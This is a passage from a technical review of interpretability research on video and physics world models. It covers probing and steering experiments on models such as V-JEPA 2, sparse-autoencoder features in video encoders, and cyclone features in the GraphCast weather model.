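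Pushes meant to change an object's velocity did better. The experimenters settled on the procedure using three copies of the model, then tested it on three new copies. The intended push met all the criteria in two of the new copies, while random pushes of equal size met them in none. This is a much stronger result than a rising curve. However, the model receives noisy numerical positions and velocities instead of images, and its training included examples of edited velocities.

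Yao and colleagues ran the comparison on image-based models, including DIAMOND. They tested two kinds of edit based on linear probes, in three models and three tasks, and scored how accurately the edited frame showed the scene. Accuracy improved by more than one percentage point in only two of the 18 combinations. It rose by 3.05 points for the terrain in DIAMOND's version of the platform game CoinRun, where random edits of equal size produced no improvement, and by 2.17 points in STORM's version of the survival game Crafter.

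The edited layers could support larger corrections. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activations with those the model computes from the real observation, the gains in the same two cases were 7.62 and 8.32 points. Their probes may have had too little data, because each task supplied only 15 to 36 training events for fitting the edits. So the study doesn't refute the idea that scenes are encoded along directions, but it shows that a usable direction is hard to find, even in one of the models on which Zhang's probes did well.

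### Readable states that probes cannot steer

More data would not obviously solve the problem. Brodjian and colleagues fitted linear probes on about 1.2 million examples and used nearly the same transformer for two very different worlds, Othello and Rayworld. In Rayworld, two discs drift across a plane at constant velocity. The model receives each moment as a strip of 128 pixels, viewed from a point at the edge of the plane, and predicts the next strip.

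A linear probe recovers the discs' positions and velocities from the Rayworld model's activations with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.31 from the raw strips. To move a disc, the experimenters made the smallest change to the activations that would shift the probe's reading to the new position. At full strength, the probe then reads the new position exactly, but the model's prediction does not change to match. Across all the layers and strengths tested, the best Edit Index was −0.10, with an Edit Fidelity of 0.04. In standard Othello, the same kind of edit reached +0.82 and 0.70.

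Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network to map the simulator's state directly to a full set of activations for one layer. Overwriting that layer with the result gave an Edit Index of +0.59, so the model can be edited. Activations that make it draw the disc in its new place exist, but following the probe's directions doesn't lead to them. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the model never computes where the discs are in the plane. It may instead shift the recent strips and gradually refine them into the next one, which would still leave the positions readable.

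Changing the rules of Othello shows the difference between reading and steering even more clearly. In one variant, pieces never flip, and every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern. The probe reads that board perfectly, even in an untrained model, because a piece's location determines its colour. Edits to a piece's colour fail completely, with an index of −0.95. Colour adds no information beyond location, so the model has no separate colour direction to edit.

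On this account, whether a concept has a usable direction depends on what the model must keep to predict. Brodjian and colleagues tested the idea by changing the viewpoint between Rayworld frames and making the model summarise the scene before it learned the next viewpoint, so that a summary tied to one view would no longer be enough. In a version with 8 pixels per strip, the Edit Index of the linear probe's edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain was smaller with 128 pixels and disappeared when the model could look back at the whole history while drawing the frame. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that changing the training can make a dynamics model's directions more useful, though it comes from a very simple world.

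### Directions for motion

Zhang's labels cover the positions of the ball and paddles and the score in the present frame, but not how anything moves. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss what the transformer encodes about time and proposes probes that use sequences of frames. The Rayworld probes did include velocity, but the edits changed a disc's position without changing its velocity.

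The velocity pushes in the two-object model come closest to a direction for motion, but they don't reduce to a single labelled axis. One or two directions weren't enough to pass the tests, and four was the smallest number that worked. The mixture of the four depends on the requested change and on both objects' current positions and velocities. The experimenters don't claim that any of the four directions means "velocity".

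According to linear approximations that the experimenters fitted to the model's updates, only about 2 to 3% of the push's influence remains in the four directions after one step, and the rest spreads through the other dimensions of the 192-number state. The four directions are therefore useful for setting a new velocity, but a probe that read only those directions during the rollout would miss most of what the push had changed.

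## The view that motion is spread too widely for a single label

Four directions were enough to set an object's velocity in the small two-object model. Encoders trained on real video seem to need many more. Joseph and colleagues, a group based mainly at Meta, probed such encoders for a rolling ball's heading, the angle at which it moves. They could read the heading from dozens of separate directions in the activations, and editing any one of those directions changed almost nothing. They conclude that the encoders have no compact variable for motion. If they are right, no small part of the activations could be labeled "motion". Their February 2026 preprint and the version published that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, reach the same conclusion, though the abstract was rewritten.

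### Two encoders and two sets of videos

V-JEPA 2 learns by filling gaps in video. An encoder processes the visible parts of a clip, and a second network, the predictor, predicts features of the hidden parts. The correct features come from another copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) gives the training error of the original V-JEPA. Without a weighting for distance, it is

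L = average of |ẑ − h|

where ẑ stands for the predicted features and h for the correct ones. V-JEPA 2 learned this way from more than a million hours of internet video, according to *Probing the Latent World* (2026). VideoMAE-v2 also learns from clips with most patches hidden, but it has to reconstruct the missing pixels. Its developers discard the part that draws them after training and keep the encoder.

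Joseph and colleagues studied the frozen encoders of VideoMAE-v2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Most of their detailed results come from the smallest V-JEPA 2, called Large, which has 24 layers. It divides a 16-frame clip into 8 time steps of 14 by 14 patches and represents each of the 1,568 patches with 1,024 numbers. The input to the probes is usually an average over all patches.

The encoder receives the whole clip, including the frames in which the ball has already moved. A probe on the encoder therefore shows how the network represents motion that is already in its input. The predictor does the forecasting, and Joseph and colleagues did not probe it.

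One of the two sets of videos is IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes in matched pairs. One video in each pair is physically possible, while the other shows an object vanishing, appearing from nowhere, changing shape, or leaving its path. The two videos differ only at a single "breakpoint" frame.

The other set shows one ball from above, rolling in a straight line without friction. In 392 videos the ball moves at constant speed, and these cover 8 headings, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions. In another 280 it starts at rest and accelerates. Each video lasts two thirds of a second.

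### A jump one third of the way through the network

In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that models predicting in a learned feature space, such as V-JEPA, could tell possible from impossible events, while models predicting pixels stayed closer to chance. Joseph and colleagues later asked where in V-JEPA the difference between possible and impossible events becomes readable.

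In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes on the early layers separated possible from impossible videos with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% around one third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third, and fell towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the region where accuracy jumps the "Physics Emergence Zone". A similar jump occurs in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in smaller versions.

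Probes that detect shuffled frames improved at the same depth, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising everyday actions did not. The jump therefore seems to involve tasks that depend on the order of events over the whole clip, rather than all tasks.

Whether it involves physics is less certain. Joseph and colleagues argue that the matched pairs force a probe to rely on motion, since texture and colour don't distinguish the two videos. But an object that vanishes also causes a sudden change between two frames. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) measured the size of such local changes in a compressed version of the IntPhys videos, before any video model had processed them. A linear readout of that one measure picked out the impossible video in 78% of pairs. Choosing within a pair is easier than judging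 videos one by one, and 78% is below the best V-JEPA 2 scores, so this cue may not explain the whole jump. But part of the jump could come from layers that have begun to register abrupt changes, with no knowledge of what objects can do.

A further experiment suggests that the early layers already contain much of the information needed to tell possible events from impossible ones. Joseph and colleagues trained new V-JEPA 2 predictors on the features of each encoder layer and tested how well the predictors' errors separated the two kinds of event. The middle layers gave the best results, but even the first layer did well, presumably because the predictor could derive information from the features that a linear probe could not.

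### Speed before heading

On the rolling-ball videos, probes could read speed from the earliest layers but could read heading reliably only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. Joseph and colleagues compare this to the primate visual system, in which early areas respond to motion at particular places and later areas pool those responses over the whole field of view.

The change at layer 8 is partly in where the information is. In earlier layers, no single patch carries enough information to reveal the heading, although a probe on the average of all patches does moderately well by combining weak signals. From layer 8 on, many individual patches carry enough, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half, which it did not do in earlier layers.

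This spread can lower the scores that network dissection gives to units that detect motion. Suppose the ball fills 2 of the 196 patches in a time step, and a unit responds to leftward motion on 50 patches, including those two. Its IoU with "ball moving left" is 2/50, or 0.04, right at the cut-off for a label. The unit may still be an excellent indicator of leftward motion, which would show up if it were tested against a label for the whole clip instead of an outline of the ball.

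Joseph and colleagues also found that probes could read acceleration as early as velocity. They take this as evidence that the network doesn't first work out velocity and then calculate how it changes. But the accelerating balls can't settle this, because each one starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate. At any given moment, a ball with twice the acceleration is moving twice as fast and has travelled twice as far, so a probe trained to report acceleration could be reading speed or distance instead. Using balls with different starting speeds would separate acceleration from speed and distance.

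The evidence from busier scenes is also weaker. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of several objects moving and colliding, probes for the velocity of individual objects improved at about the same depth, but their R² stayed below about 0.4, compared with 0.97 for the heading probe on the single ball.

### Plausibility and heading in separate subspaces

Joseph and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2, like the physics engine of a video game, stores an object's motion once and uses it for every purpose, including judging whether an event is possible. They compared the directions that their probes used for heading, speed and plausibility. Each group of directions spans a subspace, a smaller space within the 1,024 dimensions.

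They measured the angles between these subspaces, where 90 degrees means that two subspaces have nothing in common. The average angle between the heading and plausibility subspaces was 69 to 75 degrees from the zone until the last few layers. For speed and plausibility, it was 80 to 83 degrees. Large subspaces overlap by chance, so an angle below 90 degrees is not enough to show that they share more than chance would produce. A random subspace of k dimensions captures on average k/1,024 of any other direction. In layer 8, the heading subspace has 136 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3%. Its measured overlap with plausibility was 12.9%.

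The measurement shows that a label for heading can't double as a label for plausibility, or the reverse. Joseph and colleagues say that it also rules out reuse of heading in the plausibility judgement, which goes too far. Suppose the network classifies a video as impossible whenever the ball's heading changes without a collision. It would have to compare the headings before and after the change and store the result along some new direction. That direction could be exactly perpendicular to those for heading, even though the network had used heading to compute the result.

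### Removing local attention

Joseph and colleagues then looked for the computation behind both abilities. In a transformer, each patch gathers information from other patches through attention, and each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. In most layers of V-JEPA 2, the heads gather information over about the same distance. In the Physics Emergence Zone, some heads gather it mainly from patches close in space and time.

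To test whether this local attention matters, the experimenters blocked it only in the zone. They zeroed the attention to patches within a chosen distance and scaled up the rest to compensate. They used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to test an ability that doesn't depend on motion.

| Attention blocked | Heading, R² | Heading from single patches, R² | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
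|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 0.53 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 0.64 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | below 0 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 0.41 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Blocking only attention to nearby places, or only attention to nearby moments, barely affects the heading. Blocking both almost destroys it but lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The network can apparently recover the heading from either source, so an experimenter who ablated one at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered.

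Joseph and colleagues take the table as evidence that heading and plausibility share a mechanism. The last two rows fit that reading less well. With both kinds of nearby attention blocked, heading is nearly unreadable but plausibility is still well above chance. With three time steps blocked, plausibility falls to chance and heading survives. Both abilities need local attention, but not the same parts of it. The study also doesn't test blocking an equal amount of distant attention, or blocking local attention in other layers, so heading may simply be easy to disrupt.

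### What a population code is

Individual units in V-JEPA 2 respond to heading, and a researcher can label them. At the end of the Physics Emergence Zone, most units in the fully connected parts of the layers respond most strongly to one heading and progressively less to headings further from it. Together, their preferred headings cover the whole circle. Neuroscientists call this a population code because it takes the whole group of units to specify a value.

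Take four units that prefer right (0°), up (90°), left (180°) and down (270°). Each responds with 1 + cos(θ − p), where θ is the ball's heading and p is the unit's preferred heading, so its response runs from 0 to 2. For a ball moving at 30°, to the right and slightly up, the responses are:

- right, 1.87
- up, 1.50
- left, 0.13
- down, 0.50

The "right" unit alone doesn't determine the heading, because it also responds with 1.87 to a ball moving at −30°, but all four units together do. Right minus left is about 1.73 and up minus down is 1.00, which are proportional to the horizontal and vertical components of a 30° heading.

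The label a unit receives would depend on the threshold. Over the eight headings in the videos, the "right" unit responds with 2 to rightward motion, 1.71 to the two neighbouring diagonals, 1 to up and down, and less to the rest. If only the strongest eighth of its responses count as active, its IoU with "moving right" is 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active for three headings and its IoU is 1/3. Either way, the label "right" is correct but leaves out that the unit's middling response to upward motion helps represent that motion.

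Joseph and colleagues found each unit's preferred heading by fitting

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

to its activation y. The preferred heading is the angle at which this curve peaks. They fitted the curve separately at every patch and time step and, for each range of headings, kept the best fit at any position. This makes the labels less secure than they look. The balls start within 2 metres of the centre, so a patch 3 metres to the right only ever sees balls that have moved rightwards. A unit that merely signalled a ball at that patch would appear to prefer rightward motion. The same problem should affect the first layer, however, and there the fits show no orderly arrangement. So something about heading does become organised by layer 8, even if the tuning of a particular unit could partly reflect position.

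### Counting directions and steering them

Joseph and colleagues report that rotating the activations within the plane of the circle doesn't steer the heading well, even though the headings lie in order around it. They suspect that the heading occupies many more dimensions than the plane's two.

To count the directions that encode heading, the researchers trained a linear probe for heading, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until the probes failed. They had to remove about 40 to 50 directions in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output. For plausibility, they had to remove about 20. These counts depend on the criterion for failure. Under a stricter criterion in the same study, heading occupies 136 dimensions in layer 8 and exactly 400 in each of the last four layers, which suggests the procedure had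 reached a limit.

The experimenters then tested steering by editing the layer 8 activations so that a set of successive probes would all output 90°, whatever the ball's actual heading. Editing with one probe left an average error of more than 80°. The eight headings are on average 90° from the target, so this edit had almost no effect. Editing with all the probes reduced the error to below 0.5°.

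The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the edit appears to be measured with the same probes used to design it. A fairer test in the appendix uses a separate probe, trained on different videos, and the edit does carry over to it. This probe's readings were 82.9° from the target before steering, still more than 50° away after an edit based on one to five probes, and 11.9° away after an edit based on 20.

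Redundancy would explain why an edit based on one probe fails. Suppose ten groups of units each represent the ball's heading, and a later part of the model averages them as vectors. If the ball moves at 0° and an experimenter turns one group to 90°, the average becomes about 6°, whereas turning all ten makes it 90°.

Steering may not always require dozens of directions. Let A be the average activations for balls moving right and B the average for balls moving up. Adding B − A to the activations for rightward clips shifts any linear probe's average output from its average for "right" to its average for "up". A separate probe that reads both headings accurately would therefore have to output "up". Joseph and colleagues built their edits from probe weights, which can point well away from B − A, particularly when a probe has 1,024 weights and only 240 training videos. Their result shows that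 the directions used by individual probes work poorly for steering. It is weaker evidence against the view that concepts are directions, since B − A is one direction, though it probably involves a large share of the units.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a separate study presented at ICML in 2026, agrees with Joseph and colleagues about how widely the information is spread. It used 400 synthetic clips with eight headings and an encoder of the same size. Its heading subspace involved 57% of the dimensions, and ablating it in layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions. But its probes named the heading correctly 96% of the time in layer 4, well before the supposed jump, so the depth at which heading "emerges" seems to depend on how one measures it. The study also describes motion as a "causally functional latent variable", which is nearly the opposite interpretation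 of a similar pattern.

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, played 1,200 everyday video clips backwards, mirrored them or changed their speed, and tested whether the features of the newer V-JEPA 2.1 changed in a shared direction. The shared part of the change would be 100% if every clip's features moved along the same line, and about 0.1% if the changes were random. It was roughly 3% to 17%, depending on the encoder's size and the kind of edit. For VideoMAE, which learns from pixels, playing clips backwards gave only 0.3%. V-JEPA therefore has a common axis for reversed motion that experimenters can find from a few examples, but most of the change in a clip's features is specific to that clip.

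### Steering plausibility with one vector

Nahid Alam's *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* seems to contradict the view that many directions are needed. Alam steered VideoMAE with a single concept activation vector, the weights of a linear probe scaled to length one, and reports complete control.

Alam steered plausibility rather than heading. The probe learned to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos in VideoMAE-base, an older and smaller encoder with 12 layers. Its accuracy peaked at about 70% in layer 5. Alam then added the vector to every patch and ran 72 test videos. A push of strength 5 in one direction raised the probability of "impossible" to 1 for nearly all of them, and the opposite push lowered it to 0.

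The success follows almost entirely from the way Alam measured it. The probe that judged the steered activations was the layer 5 probe whose weights Alam had added. With w for the weights, b for the probe's constant, h for the average activations and α for the strength of the push, the probe's score before it becomes a probability is

w · (h + α w/‖w‖) + b = w · h + b + α‖w‖

The last term grows with α regardless of what the video shows or what the network has learned. A probe trained on random labels would respond to its own weights in the same way. A large enough α makes the probe label every video "impossible", which is what happened.

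Alam also reports that steering works only in layers 0 to 5, and infers that the network represents plausibility there. Steering in layers 6 to 11 changed none of the judgements, but it could not have, because the judgements came from a probe on layer 5 and information in this network flows only forwards. Probe accuracy also varied too little across layers to locate plausibility in one zone, at 69.8% in the first layer, 70.1% at its peak and 66.0% in the last. This fits the report by Joseph and colleagues that smaller VideoMAE encoders lack a reliable jump.

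The two steering results don't conflict. One concerns a yes-or-no judgement, which needs only one axis, and the other concerns an angle, which needs at least two numbers. More importantly, the tests differed. Joseph and colleagues tested whether an edit based on one probe would produce the intended reading on another, and it didn't. Alam tested an edit on the same probe it was based on, where it was bound to work. Testing Alam's vector with a second probe, trained on separate videos, would show whether it captures plausibility more generally.

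One remaining difference is that Alam's successive probes for plausibility failed after two or three rounds, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. VideoMAE-base might store plausibility more compactly, or the difference might only reflect that a probe with 70% accuracy is much closer to chance than one with 90%.

Neither study measured how steering affects the model's own output. Joseph and colleagues edited activations at layer 8 and read the result there with a probe, without passing the edited activations to the predictor. Alam used VideoMAE-base without its decoder, so there was no picture to inspect, and names decoding the steered activations into video as a next step. Information that a probe can read can also go unused by later components. Kim, Kim and Choi attached a language model to V-JEPA 2.1 and trained it on ordinary captions and questions. A linear probe on the encoder could tell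 which part of a clip ran faster with 87% accuracy, but the language model answered the same questions at chance.

### Encoders and models that generate frames

Joseph and colleagues limit their claims to encoders trained on masked video, and say that models that generate frames, whether step by step or by diffusion, may represent motion differently. They left out diffusion models because repeated denoising makes it harder to locate a representation. They also mention a transformer trained on fluid simulations, in which other researchers could steer recognisable phenomena with only a few directions, so whether a model has compact variables may depend on its training data and method.

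In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested that limit on three large video generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They rendered 200 videos for each of three scenarios, including a rolling ball, added noise to them, and probed the generators' activations during a denoising pass. Their results differ from those on V-JEPA 2 in two ways. Linear probes could read the physical quantities from the first few layers through to the last, with no sudden jump a third of the way in. The information was also concentrated at the object. Probes that read only the patches around the ball, 1% to 2% of the total, did better than probes that read the average of all patches.

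If this holds more widely, network dissection may work better in these generators than in V-JEPA 2, at least for motion. However, Kneifl and colleagues did not label single units, and each patch near the ball could still encode the ball's direction of motion across units as widely as V-JEPA 2 does.

Their steering experiment comes closer to what a useful explanation of prediction requires, because its outcome is visible in the generated video. They trained a probe for the ball's rolling direction on the full set of activations, without averaging over patches. When they added the probe's weights to the activations during generation, the ball rolled the other way. The vector has separate weights for every patch, so it specifies a pattern across the whole clip, even though using it is in one sense steering along a single direction, which Joseph and colleagues found ineffective in V-JEPA 2. A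 person can name the whole pattern "rolls the other way", but no single unit or patch in it has that meaning.

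## Features found without labels and named afterwards

Most of the methods described so far start from a concept and search the network for units or directions that match it. To avoid depending on a list of concepts, some researchers first use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations, then try to work out what the patterns mean.

Kowal and colleagues applied this idea to video transformers in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024). Their algorithm groups activations into regions that extend over space and time, clusters similar regions from different videos into candidate concepts, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model's output. More recent work mostly uses sparse autoencoders.

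### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger, frozen one. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common version. Let x be the 768 activations of a video encoder at one patch of one frame. The autoencoder then works in three steps:

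1. It multiplies x by learned weights to get a score for each of 6,144 features, and sets negative scores to zero.
2. It keeps the 64 highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of x.

In symbols, with z for the list of scores and x̂ for the approximation,

z = TopK( ReLU( W₁(x − b) + c ) )

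x̂ = W₂z + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·L_aux

The columns of W₂ are the feature directions, and b and c are learned constants. The first term of the loss L is the reconstruction error. The second trains features that have dropped out of use to reconstruct the remaining error, so that the dictionary doesn't fill up with dead features.

A dictionary of this kind can recover concepts that no single unit represents. In the earlier example, two units represent three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder that has those three directions in its dictionary, but can use only one feature at a time, exactly describes the first concept when it is present alone at strength 1. If the second concept is also present at strength 0.4, the best single feature is still the first, now at 0.8, and the second concept is left in the reconstruction error.

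The loss rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features. It doesn't reward features that people can name.

### Putting names to numbered features

After training, a feature is a numbered entry in the dictionary, such as 2,817, with no name. People usually name it by collecting the examples that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. This reintroduces human judgement, because someone has to choose which of the thousands of features to examine, how many examples to view and which shared property to name. For example, eight clips of a hand pushing a cup off a table share the pushing, but also a hand, a cup, a table and probably indoor lighting, and the feature might respond to any of these.

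Dokme and Vishwanath illustrate their dictionary with a feature that is active on flat surfaces and another that is active on clips labelled "Pushing [something] off the table". Most features don't match an action so neatly. For each of 50 leading features, they counted the largest number of its eight strongest clips that showed the same action. The lowest possible count is 1, and the standard autoencoder's features averaged 1.36, with a maximum of 3. A reader who saw only the illustrations would expect a much closer match. However, the features may still correspond to objects or surfaces, and the 174 action labels are narrow.

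Automatic scores still depend on judgement. A popular one measures how similar the examples that activate a feature most strongly are to each other, assuming that a feature with one meaning will have similar examples. Features from the video encoder VideoMAE scored about 0.97, and those from the image encoder DINOv2 about 0.36, but each encoder was used to measure the similarity of its own examples. When Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP to measure similarity for both, each scored about 0.68, so the apparent difference in clarity came largely from the choice of encoder used for scoring.

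### Features that flicker between frames

The autoencoder encodes every patch of every video frame separately, so it may represent the same object with different features from one frame to the next, a problem that doesn't arise with still images.

Suppose only one of two features can take the last of the 64 places. In one frame the first scores 0.51 and the second 0.50. In the next frame the light changes slightly and the order reverses. The first feature drops from 0.51 to zero and the second jumps from zero to 0.51, although the encoder's activations have hardly changed. A feature for a hand pushing an object can therefore be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6.

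Dokme and Vishwanath measured continuity as the correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames. They trained the autoencoders on 10,000 clips of people handling objects. In DINOv2, the correlation was 0.435 for the original activations and 0.277 for the autoencoder's features, a drop of 36%.

Their main remedy is an extra term in the loss. If s(p, q) is the similarity between the features at patch p in one frame and at patch q in the next, the term is the average over patches of

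−log [ exp( s(p, p)/τ ) / Σ_q exp( s(p, q)/τ ) ]

The numerator rewards the autoencoder for using the same features at the same place in consecutive frames. The denominator also sums over other patches, including patches from other clips, so the autoencoder can't lower the loss by using the same features for every patch. The constant τ sets how sharply the term separates the matching patch from the rest.

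A second change, Matryoshka grouping, requires the first fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. This pushes the more general features into that fifth and leaves the fine detail to the rest.

| DINOv2 features | Correlation between frames | Reconstruction, R² | Accuracy at naming the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.435 | not applicable | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.277 | 0.454 | 19.1% |
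| With the extra loss term | 0.299 | 0.320 | 20.2% |
| With both changes, tuned for continuity | 0.462 | 0.281 | 20.0% |

The extra term alone recovered about a seventh of the lost continuity, while the two changes together more than restored it. Smoothing the standard features over time did much worse, raising the correlation to 0.280 and cutting the accuracy to 7.1%.

A score of 0.462 may not be better than 0.435, because a dictionary that is more continuous than the activations it describes must leave out some of their changes, as the lower R² also suggests. Anyone studying prediction wants to explain those changes. The extra term also compares fixed positions, so if a ball rolls from one patch to the next, the term penalises the autoencoder for letting the ball's feature move with it. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge a version of this problem for moving cameras and suspect that it explains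 the weaker results on a second set of videos.

They also tested whether particular features mattered. Setting the ten most important features to zero lowered an action classifier's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features did not lower it. But they removed the features from the classifier's input, not from the video encoder, so the test only shows what the classifier relies on. Oddly, removing the top 100 features did less damage than removing the top ten, leaving accuracy at 16.1%. The classifier was also almost as accurate with an autoencoder that used fixed random directions (19.6%) as with one that used learned directions (19.7%). Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the learned directions are meaningful, although they gave much better reconstructions.

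### Dictionaries for image and video generators

Researchers have also edited sparse autoencoder features in image generators such as SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can produce an image in one denoising step. TIDE adapts the method to diffusion transformers that take many steps, whose activations change meaning as the noise disappears.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to text-to-video models in *EraseSAE*. They aimed to stop a model from producing unwanted content, such as explicit material or the faces of public figures, without spoiling the rest of the video. Their autoencoder has one group of features for the general scene and another for the concepts to be erased, with a separate subgroup for each concept.

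To train it, they locate the concept in each frame by measuring which parts of the video attend most strongly, within the generator, to the concept's word in the prompt. Inside those regions, the loss pushes the scene features toward zero and makes the concept features supply what is missing. Outside them, it penalises any activity in the concept features.

After training, Wang and colleagues run the generator on pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and pick out the features whose activity differs most. During generation, they suppress the concept only where those features are active, updating the region at every denoising step. They report a 34.5% improvement in erasure accuracy over the strongest earlier method, and an 8.3% improvement in a measure of how well the picture's structure is preserved.

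This method is useful for editing videos, but it can't discover concepts that nobody has written a prompt for. Wang and colleagues say that surgical erasure needs features with a single meaning, and their loss creates such features by tying each one to a word chosen in advance. The result shows that they can isolate a named concept in a video generator, but not which concepts the generator would have separated without the names.

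### Cyclones and sea ice in a weather model

Some dynamics models predict physical systems, where labels such as "tree" and "airplane" don't help. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It can forecast many days ahead by using its own predictions as input. Each of its 16 layers has 512 activations at each of 40,962 mesh points around the globe.

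MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's activations from four decades of weather data. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features for layer 8, and up to 32 can be active at each point. They note that naming features is harder here than in language models because physicists disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow.

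The labels for extreme weather came from an existing catalogue in which people had outlined tropical cyclones on maps. The feature that best matched the outlines from 2019 to 2021 had an F1 score of 0.48, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.32. F1 balances false alarms against misses and runs from 0 to 1. The best single unit had an F1 score of 0.01. The autoencoder found the feature without labels, but labels were still necessary to name it.

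The gap is large, but MacMillan and Ouellette go too far in calling the unit essentially random. Points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1, so guessing "cyclone" everywhere would give an F1 of only 0.0002. Like the classifier's airplane unit, a unit that scores 0.01 could carry real information and still raise far too many false alarms. Units did better on atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), where the best one scored 0.30, slightly below the features from all but one of the autoencoders. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure pattern stops weather systems from moving on as usual, no feature in any dictionary scored above 0.1.

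Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast receives no data on ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. The correlation is weak evidence because sea ice is seasonal, and so is much else near the poles. When MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, its features also had yearly rhythms. A stronger test would check how the features behaved in years with unusually little ice for the season. Other features followed the layout of GraphCast's mesh and had no visible connection with the weather, so a pattern can recur reliably without representing anything in the atmosphere.

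The cyclone feature has better support because MacMillan and Ouellette also tested how changing its activation affects the forecast. They multiplied the activation by 1 + γ at each of 40 forecast steps, or ten days, starting as Hurricane Ida intensified. Negative values of γ weakened the predicted storm and positive values strengthened it, and each larger value they tried between −0.5 and 0.5 gave a stronger storm. The storm kept roughly to its path and faded over land, except at the highest setting, which produced a runaway storm. At moderate settings, wind and pressure around the eye stayed in the balance that physics requires.

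The edit visibly changed the rollout, which few of the studies of video models achieved. MacMillan and Ouellette themselves caution that the feature might only respond to strong rotation, and that later layers might have restored the physical balance by repairing the edit. They also don't report scaling other features by the same amounts. A feature for low pressure or high wind could strengthen a hurricane too, because multiplying a feature changes the forecast only where that feature is already active.

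### Five dictionaries for the same layer

Training an autoencoder a second time may produce a different dictionary. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random seed, and compared them with records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

All five dictionaries had a feature that matched the position of cyclones, but the median F1 of the best feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. That feature beat the second-best by 0.308 in one dictionary and by only 0.027 in another. Liu and colleagues conclude against identifying the model's information about cyclones with any single feature. This counts against treating the 0.48 feature as a part of GraphCast, but not against the claim that GraphCast represents cyclones.

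Even the best feature, labelled "cyclone", fits its name for only part of a storm's life. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy while the storm was developing, reached an F1 of 0.846 near the storm's peak, and faded before the storm did. "Well-organised cyclone" would be a more accurate label.

The most interesting result for prediction comes from comparing layers. In each layer, Liu and colleagues took the feature that best matched the cyclones' present positions, then scored the same activations against the positions six hours later, as suggested earlier for current and next frames in game simulators. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present at least as well as the future. From layer 8 onward, they matched the future better, even though they had been chosen for matching the present. This suggests that GraphCast moves the storm forward gradually in the second half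 of its layers. Liu and colleagues caution that such a match doesn't show that GraphCast uses the features to make its forecast.

### Vortices in a fluid model

Two studies of Walrus, another physics model, reached very different conclusions about how interpretable it is. Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts the next state of many kinds of simulation, from fluids to exploding stars.

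Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, found a direction for "vortex" without using a sparse autoencoder. They took simulations of a shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, and averaged the activations of the last block before the decoder separately for simulations with and without vortices. The direction is the difference between the two averages, and its name comes from how the researchers grouped the simulations.

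Subtracting the direction during a rollout smoothed existing vortices away, and adding it to a smooth flow created new ones. Fear and colleagues ran the second test because Walrus predicts the change from each step to the next, and an edit that only shrank those changes would also have kept a flow smooth. They found two other directions in the same way. One made the boundary between fluids more or less blurred, and the other made events happen earlier or later.

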